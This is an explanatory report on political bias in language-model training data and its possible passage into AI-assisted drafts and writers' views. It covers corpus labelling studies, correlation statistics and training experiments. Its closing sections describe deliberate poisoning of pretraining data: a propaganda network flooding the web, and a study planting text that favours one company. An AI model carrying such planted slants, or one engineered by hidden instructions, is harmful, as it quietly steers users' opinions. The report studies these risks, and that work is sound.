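# Political bias in language model training data and its influence on people who draft with AI

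## How language models are trained and how people draft with them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge collections of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the writing assistants in word processors and email programs. A model is politically biased if its output consistently leans towards one side of political disputes. This matters for writing because people now draft essays, memos, speeches and legal documents with these models, and a bias in the training text could pass into the model, then into the draft, and then into the writer's own opinions.

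### Predicting the next word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) describes training as repeated prediction of the next token in real text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to reduce the error in these predictions. How a model completes a political sentence therefore depends on how similar sentences continue in its training text. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of partisan signals inside Meta's Llama 3.1 model, uses 84 unfinished sentences, including "Abortion access in America should be...".

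Suppose a collection contains this opening 1,000 times, and the next word is "protected" in 600 cases, "restricted" in 250 and "decided" (as in "decided by the states") in 150. For each case, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. The average penalty is smallest, at about 0.94, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text (60%, 25% and 15%). A model that gave each word a probability of one third would average 1.10. Next-word prediction therefore penalises equal probabilities whenever the words are not equally frequent in the text. If the counts for "protected" and "restricted" were swapped, the same procedure would produce a model that gave "restricted" the highest probability.

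In real training, few sentences recur 1,000 times, so the model has to generalise from similar passages. Its predictions also depend on all the preceding text, so "restricted" should become more likely after the masthead of a conservative magazine. A model that has had only this kind of training can continue text in many political voices, and the political leaning of its output depends partly on the prompt.

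The way software chooses words from these probabilities can exaggerate a majority in the training text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains a setting called temperature, which changes the probabilities before the software draws a word. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60/25/15 split becomes roughly 81/14/5. Software that always takes the most likely word would write "protected" every time.

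### From base model to assistant

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, and developers add books, computer code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Common Crawl pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, according to Barolo. A pre-training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Developers also choose how to filter the raw text. Türkoğlu cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that are already dominant.

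Pre-training produces a base model, which completes text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the line "Should the city cap rents?", a base model might answer the question or add a second survey question, since questions often come in lists.

Post-training, a set of later and smaller stages, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these examples; Barolo notes that modern systems often use millions, many of them synthetic. Preference training follows. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.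 If the people comparing answers find arguments for one side of the rent question more sensible, the reward model can learn that preference along with their taste for clear prose. InstructGPT relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers, and Türkoğlu reports that its developers did not regard the group as representative of the people the model would affect.

Post-training used little computing power in those early systems. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, while the supervised and preference stages of InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60, together less than 2% of that figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers have since come to rely more on post-training to improve capability. Even a stage that uses little computation can change a model's politics, so a finished chatbot's lean can't be inferred from its pre-training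 text alone. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The base models scored near zero on its overall measure of bias, and the tuned versions sat significantly further left.

### Hidden instructions and fetched pages

The system prompt also shapes what a chatbot writes, without changing the model's weights. It is a set of instructions that a company or an experimenter places ahead of the user's words, usually out of the user's sight. A company might use it to set a polite tone or forbid partisan endorsements. An experimenter can use it to make a model argue for one side, then remove it to restore the original behaviour.

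Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and adding them to the text the model works from. Türkoğlu describes a small test by Lewis and colleagues in which a model answered questions about world leaders using a searchable copy of Wikipedia from 2016. It got 70% right for leaders in office in 2016 but only 4% for those in office in 2018. When the researchers swapped in a different copy, the answers changed without retraining. Retrieval can affect political writing in a similar way, since a chatbot that searches the web before writing a memo on immigration will draw on whatever pages the search returns. A slant in that memo could come from pre-training, post-training, the system prompt or the search results, and readers can seldom tell which from the memo alone.

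### Three ways of drafting

An inline suggestion, also called autocomplete, is text that an assistant proposes at the cursor while a person writes. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) call this the most common way for AI suggestions to enter writing, since email programs and word processors offer it by default. In their experimental editor, a suggestion appeared after the writer paused, typically for two seconds, and the writer could accept, edit or ignore it. The writer still composes the text, but sees suggestions while still forming the next thought.

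The second way is to ask for a whole draft. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on this task. Some models received only a political proposition and a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly the writer agreed with it, so they had to supply every argument in a full paragraph of opinion. Others received the writer's reasons as bullet points.

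People also ask models to rewrite their own text. The student chat logs in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) contain requests such as "make it shorter and more concise", and one student wanted a better word than "lust" in the phrase "man's lust for war". The writer has already taken a position in such text, so a political lean would have to come in through word choice, emphasis or what the model leaves out. That leaves less room for it, but the last example suggests there is still some, because accusing people of an "appetite for war" is different from accusing them of a "readiness for war".

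### How many people write with AI

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing accounts for 28.1% of messages worldwide and 39.6% of work-related ones in OpenAI's usage data. These data cover only individually managed accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the data probably understate business use. Two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to modify, edit or translate the user's own text, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

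The pattern is similar in office software. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. The count leaves out AI help that people use directly inside a document or an email, so it probably misses a good deal of drafting.

Surveys give lower and less tidy numbers. For YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens in April 2026, 41% said they use AI tools to help them write at least rarely, 23% at least monthly and 4% daily, while 54% said never. YouGov then asked the users how they had used the tools:

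| Use of AI in writing | Share of those who write with AI |
|---|---|
| Doing research | 51% |
| Generating ideas | 51% |
| Rewording sentences or phrases | 45% |
| Writing parts of a document or message | 38% |
| Revising a whole document or message | 32% |
| Writing a whole document, then editing and sending it | 22% |
| Writing a whole document and sending it unedited | 14% |

The last row amounts to about 6% of adult citizens. Wording matters a great deal in such polls. Elsewhere in the same survey, only 24% said they had ever used AI to "draft or proofread written content", presumably because help with writing can also include research and brainstorming. In a July 2025 AP-NORC poll reported by Newsday (2025), about one-third of Americans said they used AI to help write emails. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks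 at work, but it did not report writing separately. None of these sources measures how much of the writing is political, though legislators, officials and lawyers also draft with AI.

### Stances, leans and shifts

A stance is support for or opposition to one policy, expressed in a text or in a model's answer. A political lean is a consistent tilt of many stances towards one side, relative to a reference point. A model whose answers favour public health insurance and strict gun laws may be to the left of the average American voter but near the middle of another country's electorate. Researchers who use different reference points can therefore disagree about which way a model leans, even when they agree on what it answered.

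A model's default lean is the lean it shows when nobody has told it to take a side. Engineered bias is a one-sided position that experimenters give a model on purpose, usually through a hidden instruction. For instance, Bhat and colleagues had their assistant argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They chose an openly one-sided model as an extreme case, to make the process of influence easier to observe.

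An attitude shift is a change in the opinion a person reports, compared with a control group or with that person's own earlier answer. Studies measure opinions on different scales, so many of them convert a shift into the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

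Suppose 500 people write about rent control unaided and another 500 write with an assistant whose suggestions favour it. Everyone then rates their support from 0 to 100. The unaided group averages 50, the assisted group averages 54, and the standard deviation is 20, so *d* = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5, which here would take a gap of 10 points, medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random person from the assisted group would report more support than a random person from the unaided group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. If people agreed more closely and the standard deviation were only 8, the same 4-point gap would give a *d* of 0.5.

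### Four claims and the studies that can test them

The worry about political bias in AI-assisted drafting rests on four claims: the training data lean politically, the model learns that lean, the lean enters people's drafts, and drafting with such a model shifts the writer's own views. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

Researchers test the claim about data by sampling documents from a training collection and classifying their politics. Barolo points out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the detailed make-up of their training data private, so researchers have to measure the political content of open collections such as Dolma and assume that the private ones are similar.

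Training experiments can test whether the data cause a model's lean. Researchers train copies of one model on different text and compare the results, as *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) did with six partisan collections and two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Audits, in which researchers put political questions to a finished chatbot, can show that a model leans but not why. They are far cheaper than training experiments, though, and can cover the commercial products that people use.

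Researchers can test the claim about drafts by comparing texts that people wrote with and without AI. People who choose to use AI may differ politically from those who avoid it, so the better designs compare texts by the same writer. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 British adults wrote their own opinion paragraphs and also edited AI-generated ones on the same propositions, and separate readers rated both kinds without knowing which was which. The researchers call a systematic difference between the two sets of ratings a distortion.

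Testing the last claim, that a politically biased assistant changes the writer's own opinions, requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to write with or without one and then asks for their opinions. Some researchers call the influence they are looking for latent persuasion, in which the tool makes some views easier to express than others without openly arguing for them. Deliberately biasing the assistant makes such an effect easier to detect, but doesn't show how much the default lean of an ordinary product would change anyone's opinions. Bhat and colleagues argue that writers read and weigh suggestions in the same way whether the bias is explicit or implicit. This is a reason to expect influence from ordinary assistants too, but only experiments with unmodified models can measure its size. Opinions reported minutes after writing may also fade, so detecting a lasting change would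 take repeated use and later follow-up.

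## Counting the political content of training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025) labelled the politics of documents from six open collections and compared their stances with those of models trained on them. Four of the collections are for pre-training. RefinedWeb was used to train Falcon 2, the Pile to train Pythia, and Dolma 3 and the more strictly filtered Dolmino 3 to train OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its data at every stage. The other two are post-training sets for OLMo 3, one of example responses and one of paired better and worse answers.

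### Sampling and labelling documents

The full collections are too large to label; the version of Dolma used to train the earlier OLMo 2, for example, fills 22.4 terabytes. The researchers therefore used reservoir sampling to draw random samples, typically of 200,000 documents. A program reads the collection one document at a time and keeps the first 200,000. After that, the *k*-th document replaces a random member of the sample with probability 200,000/*k*, which gives every document the same chance of being included. Two samples from Dolma, of 100,000 and 200,000 documents, gave similar left-leaning shares of 4.1% and 4.3%, so any serious error in the results has to come from the labels.

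Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labeled each document left, right or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the researchers used the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, they used Gemma 4's label. The neutral label covers both even-handed articles about political topics such as abortion and pages with no politics, which make up most of the neutral documents. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic, while a group about government and elections held only 658.

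About 5.4% of the documents in the pre-training corpora leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the post-training sets. In the pre-training corpora, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. At the average political share, 1,000 pre-training documents would include 34 that lean left and 20 that lean right at the lowest ratio, and 39 and 15 at the highest. If political documents are of average length, 5.4% of a three-trillion-token corpus is about 160 billion tokens.

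The post-training sets were more lopsided, with ratios of 6.29 and 4.47. Safety training may explain some of this. One topic the researchers found in the political documents has "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" among its most typical words, which sounds like a chatbot declining to write something offensive. Whether such a refusal is left-leaning is debatable, and because so few documents in the set are political, how the classifiers label it affects the ratio a good deal.

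### How labelling errors move the ratios

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on news articles from 94 of the most visited American outlets, which human experts had already placed on a seven-point scale from very left to very right. Gemma 4 by itself recognised 68.1% of the right-leaning articles but only 50.2% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it took the rest for neutral. This share of true cases that a classifier finds is its recall. If the same rates held for web documents, each count would need dividing by its recall, and the highest pre-training ratio would rise from 2.55 to about 3.5:

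$$2.55 \times \frac{0.681}{0.502} \approx 3.46$$

The real correction is probably smaller, since a second classifier picks up some of what Gemma 4 misses. Another error can push the other way. Nearly 95% of the documents are neutral, so even a rare mistake on neutral text adds many false political documents. If the classifiers wrongly put 1% of neutral documents on the left, nine or ten of the 39 left-leaning documents per thousand would be false, and the true ratio of left-leaning documents to the 15 right-leaning ones would be about 1.9. On the news test, Gemma 4 gave a political label to 9% of neutral articles. Its error rate on recipes and computer code must be far lower, but nobody has measured it.

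An earlier version of the study used a different classifier, Llama 3.1, and reported ratios from 2.3 to about 12. Left-leaning documents were more numerous in every collection in both versions, so this finding looks solid, but the exact ratios are much less certain.

News articles may also be an easy test. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* found that models trained to predict an article's bias tend to recognise its publisher instead. Ceron and colleagues used general-purpose models without that training, which may reduce the problem. But the largest sources of political documents in Dolma are the blog hosts BlogSpot and WordPress, and a blog post has no familiar publisher to recognise. Language models can also be biased as labellers. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that the models' labels for a political statement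 depend partly on the party attached to it, even when the party is centre-left or centre-right. Human coders in the original experiment showed this bias only towards extreme parties.

Ceron and colleagues therefore counted documents from outlets that the human experts had rated, a check that needs no language model. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. In Dolma 3 the figures were 1.09% and 0.20%. Of the documents from outlets with a lean, about 80 to 86% came from the left, depending on the corpus. However, around 74% of the outlets on the list lean left. When the earlier version of the study weighted the two groups of outlets equally, the left's share was between 59% and 65%. Outlet ratings are also coarse, because they overlook differences between topics and events within one publisher, as Haider et al. (2026) point out in *Science Advances*.

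### Skewed and unrepresentative corpora

The weighted and unweighted shares differ so much because they measure different things. A corpus is skewed if it holds more text from one side than the other. It is unrepresentative if its mix differs from that of a population it should resemble, so that judgment depends on which population is chosen.

Suppose left-leaning authors write 65% of the political text on the public web, while voters split evenly. A corpus in which 65% of the political documents lean left is a faithful sample of the web, but it is skewed and unrepresentative of voters. Deleting left-leaning documents until the sides were equal would remove the skew but make the corpus a worse sample of the web. In a country where the left wins 60% of the vote, that balanced corpus would be unrepresentative of voters even though it isn't skewed.

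The skew in the ratios above doesn't show that a web crawler or a developer favoured the left, since people who publish a lot online may lean that way. The ratios also count a 100-word post and a 10,000-word essay as one document each, although the essay has far more weight in next-word prediction.

Filtering can change which sources represent each side even when the ratio between the sides barely moves. In the OLMo 2 data, the left-to-right ratio rose only slightly, from 2.8 in the broad collection to 3.1 in the stricter one. Ceron and colleagues looked at the web domains that supplied the most political documents. In the broad collection, high-ranking news outlets among them accounted for 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In the stricter collection, the figures were 14% and 1%. The remaining right-leaning documents came almost entirely from blogs, and two fundamentalist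 Christian sites, the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, were more prominent than the conservative site Townhall. A model trained on the stricter collection may have better material for arguing one side than the other, which would matter to anyone drafting with it, but the study did not test how well the models argue.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents differ in their arguments as well as their sources. On climate, left-leaning documents stress urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones stress economic stability and national sovereignty and often propose technology or deregulation as the practical answer. A count of documents on each side does not show which of these arguments a model will use when someone asks it for a paragraph on energy policy.

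### Scoring eight issues in the corpora and the models

To connect data with models, Ceron and colleagues needed to measure both on the same scale. They chose eight broad policy issues and had a language model decide whether each left- or right-leaning document supports, opposes or takes no position on each issue. With *S* supporting and *O* opposing documents, the corpus's score on an issue is

$$\text{score} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

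The score runs from −1, when every document with a position is opposed, to 1, when every one is in favour. These are the results for RefinedWeb, with the scores worked out from the document counts that Ceron and colleagues report:

| Policy issue | Supporting | Opposing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
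| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The study treats support as the left-wing position on the first four issues and as the right-wing position on the last four. RefinedWeb therefore leans left on all eight, though only slightly on migration and on law and order.

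These scores also contain errors. The researchers tested two candidate classifiers on 200 hand-labelled documents. When either model reported a stance, it was right a little over three-quarters of the time on average, and about 69% of the time on law and order. The choice of classifier can even reverse a result. The pre-training corpora leaned against an open foreign policy in the earlier version of the study, but lean towards one in the latest counts.

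To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. Chatbots often change their answers when the wording changes, so the researchers used six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 instructions to make 72 prompts per statement. Each model answered every prompt 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million per model.

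The model's response to a statement, *r*, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by their sum. To get a score for an issue, the researchers average over its statements and give consistent answers more weight:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{\sum |r_j|\, a_j r_j}{\sum |r_j|}$$

Here *a* is 1 if agreeing with statement *j* means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. Suppose an issue has two statements that both favour more welfare spending, and a model's answers agree firmly with one (*r* = 0.9) and waver on the other (*r* = −0.1). A plain average would be 0.4, but the weighted score is (0.81 − 0.01) / 1.0 = 0.8. The weighting keeps random wavering from hiding a firm position, but it also makes the model's position look firmer than its typical answer.

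### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Each corpus and each model now has eight scores. Ceron and colleagues compared them using Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. The average across the pairs of models and training sets was 0.88. A correlation this high is what one would expect if models' political leanings come from their training data, but it is weaker evidence for that than it looks.

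Each correlation rests on only eight points. A standard way to find the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which turns *r* into a quantity *z* whose errors follow a bell curve:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.88}{0.12} \approx 1.376$$

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), which for eight issues is 1/√5, or about 0.447. The 95% confidence interval for *z* is therefore 1.376 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.499 to 2.252. Converted back into correlations, the interval is 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relation could be moderate or nearly perfect. Averaging over several pairs helps little, because every pair uses the same eight issues and the corpora closely resemble one another.

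This test is also easy to score well on. A hypothetical model that takes the most left-wing position on every issue, scoring 1 on the first four rows of the table and −1 on the last four, has a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb's scores, even though it has learned nothing from RefinedWeb. Any model that leans left on every issue, for whatever reason, will do about as well as the real models did. To show that the data shaped the model in detail, a study would need to find models that depart from the left-wing pattern on the same issues as their training data do.

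The similarity of the corpora makes that even harder. The pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second one, the model's correlation with the second corpus must be at least 0.71, and the most natural estimate is about 0.84. With only eight issues, no statistical test could distinguish 0.88 from 0.84. The data are consistent with Falcon 2 having learned its politics from RefinedWeb, but they would be about equally consistent with its having learned them from the Pile, which it was not trained on.

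Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. A model would get a perfect correlation of 1 even if each of its scores were a tenth of its corpus's. This matters for the base models, whose inconsistent answers gave them weak scores, though mostly on the same side as the later versions. In the OLMo 2 results, the correlation was already 0.88 for the base model and rose to 0.93 after post-training. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-training sets the direction, but say they can't tell whether post-training strengthens the lean or only makes the answers more consistent. Their results may be compatible with the near-zero scores of base models in *Only a Little to the Left*, because a weak, inconsistent lean would look close to neutral on a measure of size and still correlate well with the corpus.

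Ceron and colleagues say themselves that their correlation does not establish causation, which training experiments are better placed to do.

### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. One case concerned whether states may ban in-person religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

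For each case, the researchers searched five open corpora for keywords and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated how far each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average rating as the corpus's position. On a sample that people also rated, the model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.68. Eight chatbots answered the survey questions 30 times each. Two versions of OLMo were the only models known to have been trained on exactly one of these corpora, Dolma, and their answers correlated with its positions at 0.63 and 0.57.

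With 32 cases instead of eight issues, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.80 for the higher correlation, 0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases. The relation is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weaker than one would expect from the figure of 0.88.

Identifying the right corpus is a problem here too. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, whether or not they were known to have trained on them. GPT-4o was among the six, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' real training data have similar leanings, which is plausible because developers use much of the same web text. But the documents were rated by a language model, Llama 3 70B, which was also one of the chatbots tested, so some of the agreement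 could come from language models interpreting legal disputes in similar ways. T0 had no significant correlation with any corpus, and neither did BLOOMZ, which trained on many languages.

Xu and colleagues' main contribution is to compare corpora with people. The five corpora resembled one another more than they resembled the survey respondents, which is evidence that they are unrepresentative of the American public on these cases, as well as skewed. GPT-4o and both OLMo versions were also significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the human groups. The researchers tested this with the Williams test, which allows for the fact that two correlations involving the same model are not independent. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

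*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a filtered collection of web pages that Google used to train several early models. To limit the influence of any single labeller's politics, the researchers had a language model rate documents while playing people with different views. Ratings varied with the role. According to *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, one editorial on tax reform scored −0.2 for political orientation (roughly centrist) when the model played a left-wing opponent of tax increases, and 0.6 (well to the right) when it played a right-wing opponent.

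C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as gender equality and abortion rights, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. In RefinedWeb, by contrast, documents opposing free-market policies outnumber supporting ones by almost three to one. Both collections come from Common Crawl, so a real difference that large would be surprising, and the gap more likely comes from how the studies selected documents. For RefinedWeb, Ceron and colleagues scored economic stances only in documents already labeled left or right, most of which lean left, whereas the C4 study sampled documents by topic. If that explains the gap, the lean of web text on economics is still an open question, though both studies found that it leans left on social issues.

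OwnYourAI reports a correlation of 0.56 between C4's stances and those of Llama 3.2 3B. Because it covers 15 topics, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.83. The correlation for Gemma 3 4B was 0.40, which was not statistically significant. Together, the three studies make a link between corpus and model likely, but its strength is very uncertain.

### Open corpora and secret ones

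None of the open corpora is the training data of a leading commercial chatbot, and Xu and colleagues note that many companies don't disclose even the size of their training data. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), an audit of political and economic bias that left out commercial models, notes that many companies that make such models don't disclose their alignment methods or safety interventions either.

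Open corpora may well still be a reasonable guide to the data that developers keep secret. Developers draw on the same web, and the corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared, which three independent teams built with different filters, have nearly the same political mix.

But the open corpora resemble one another partly because their makers had access to the same materials. A company can buy newspaper archives and books, train on its users' conversations or generate synthetic text with an older model, and it can repeat some sources several times while using others once. Because only about one document in twenty is political, licensing one large newspaper archive could noticeably shift the balance of political text. Even less is known about companies' post-training data. Among the open datasets, those used for post-training were the most lopsided, and a company's instructions to its annotators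 could make its sets more or less so. This uncertainty is one reason Ceron and colleagues want developers to document their data in more detail.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measures how well a base model predicts texts from different parties, using the same penalty as in training. The less probable a party's texts were to the base model, the worse the instruction-tuned version translated them. The method requires only the party texts and access to the model's probabilities, so it works on models whose weights are public but whose training data are secret. It can't separate a party's opinions from its style, because unusual vocabulary raises the penalty as much as unfamiliar politics does. It also can't be used on a commercial chatbot whose maker releases only finished answers.

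## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Training experiments avoid the problems of correlation by changing the text that a model learns from. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, researchers took the pre-trained models RoBERTa and GPT-2 and continued pre-training them on one of six collections of about the same size: left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text, from either news sites or the discussion forum Reddit. A classifier removed posts that looked hateful, so the experiment tested ordinary partisan writing.

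### Partisan news and Reddit posts

The researchers measured each model with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. News text changed its social score by 0.64 points on average and its economic score by 0.61. Adding more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push the model to either extreme.

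The researchers then trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for every copy. On hate speech against Black people, the copy that had been trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100, and the copy that had been trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning copy scored higher, at 86.9 to 86.2. Copies trained on left- or right-leaning text were also stricter about misinformation from outlets with the opposite leaning.

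These gaps are small, but they suggest that a lean from pre-training can affect later tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. It is less clear how much this applies to current chatbots, because RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't write a draft, and neither model had gone through post-training.

### Chinese state media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and a different kind of political text: news that the Chinese government scripts or selects. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus that draws on Common Crawl.

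To compare two documents, the researchers counted every sequence of five words in each. If sequence *i* appears *a* times in one document and *b* times in the other, the similarity is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 0 when the documents share no sequences and 1 when they have the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 distinct sequences each would just reach 0.2 if they shared 100 of them.

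About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing those sites would leave most of them in the corpus.

Commercial training data are secret, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web in general. The phrases were probably in the models' training data.

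Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government.

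After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original model to almost 80% of 144 questions about China (margin of error about 6.5 points), where 50% would mean no change. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general, and the government's scripts add to it.

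This is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The state text came at the end of pre-training, and models tend to retain more of what they were trained on last. The state text was also an unusually large share of the model's Chinese text. The 80% figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

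### Different answers in different languages

If Chinese state text in the training data mainly affects a model's answers in Chinese, the same question should get an answer more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine human raters could not tell which language each came from. On average, 75.3% of raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With language models as judges, the answer to the Chinese-language question was rated more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

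The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. In a sample of political requests that Chinese-speaking users sent to ChatGPT, half were for text to use in school essays or work tasks, and another 18.4% were for proofreading, translation or summaries. A difference between languages could therefore affect people's drafts as well as the answers they read.

The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main audits on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and this pro-government slant was −0.89, and the newer models completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones.

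These comparisons between languages are correlational. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, and a company may tune its model differently for each language. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole. Their argument is persuasive because of the training experiment, in which the researchers controlled which text the model saw.

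### Propaganda aimed at training data

Waight and colleagues think the influence on current models has been mostly unintentional. Other governments or groups may try to influence models on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, cites investigations of a Russian network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach human readers. The model's developers responded by filtering Russian state propaganda out of their corpus, and they knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so.

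In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated whether text that outsiders spread across the public web would reach a pre-training corpus. In simulations that touched no live websites, filtering removed most of the text, but enough got through to matter. The researchers then trained models of five sizes from scratch on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text never made up more than a thousandth of the total.

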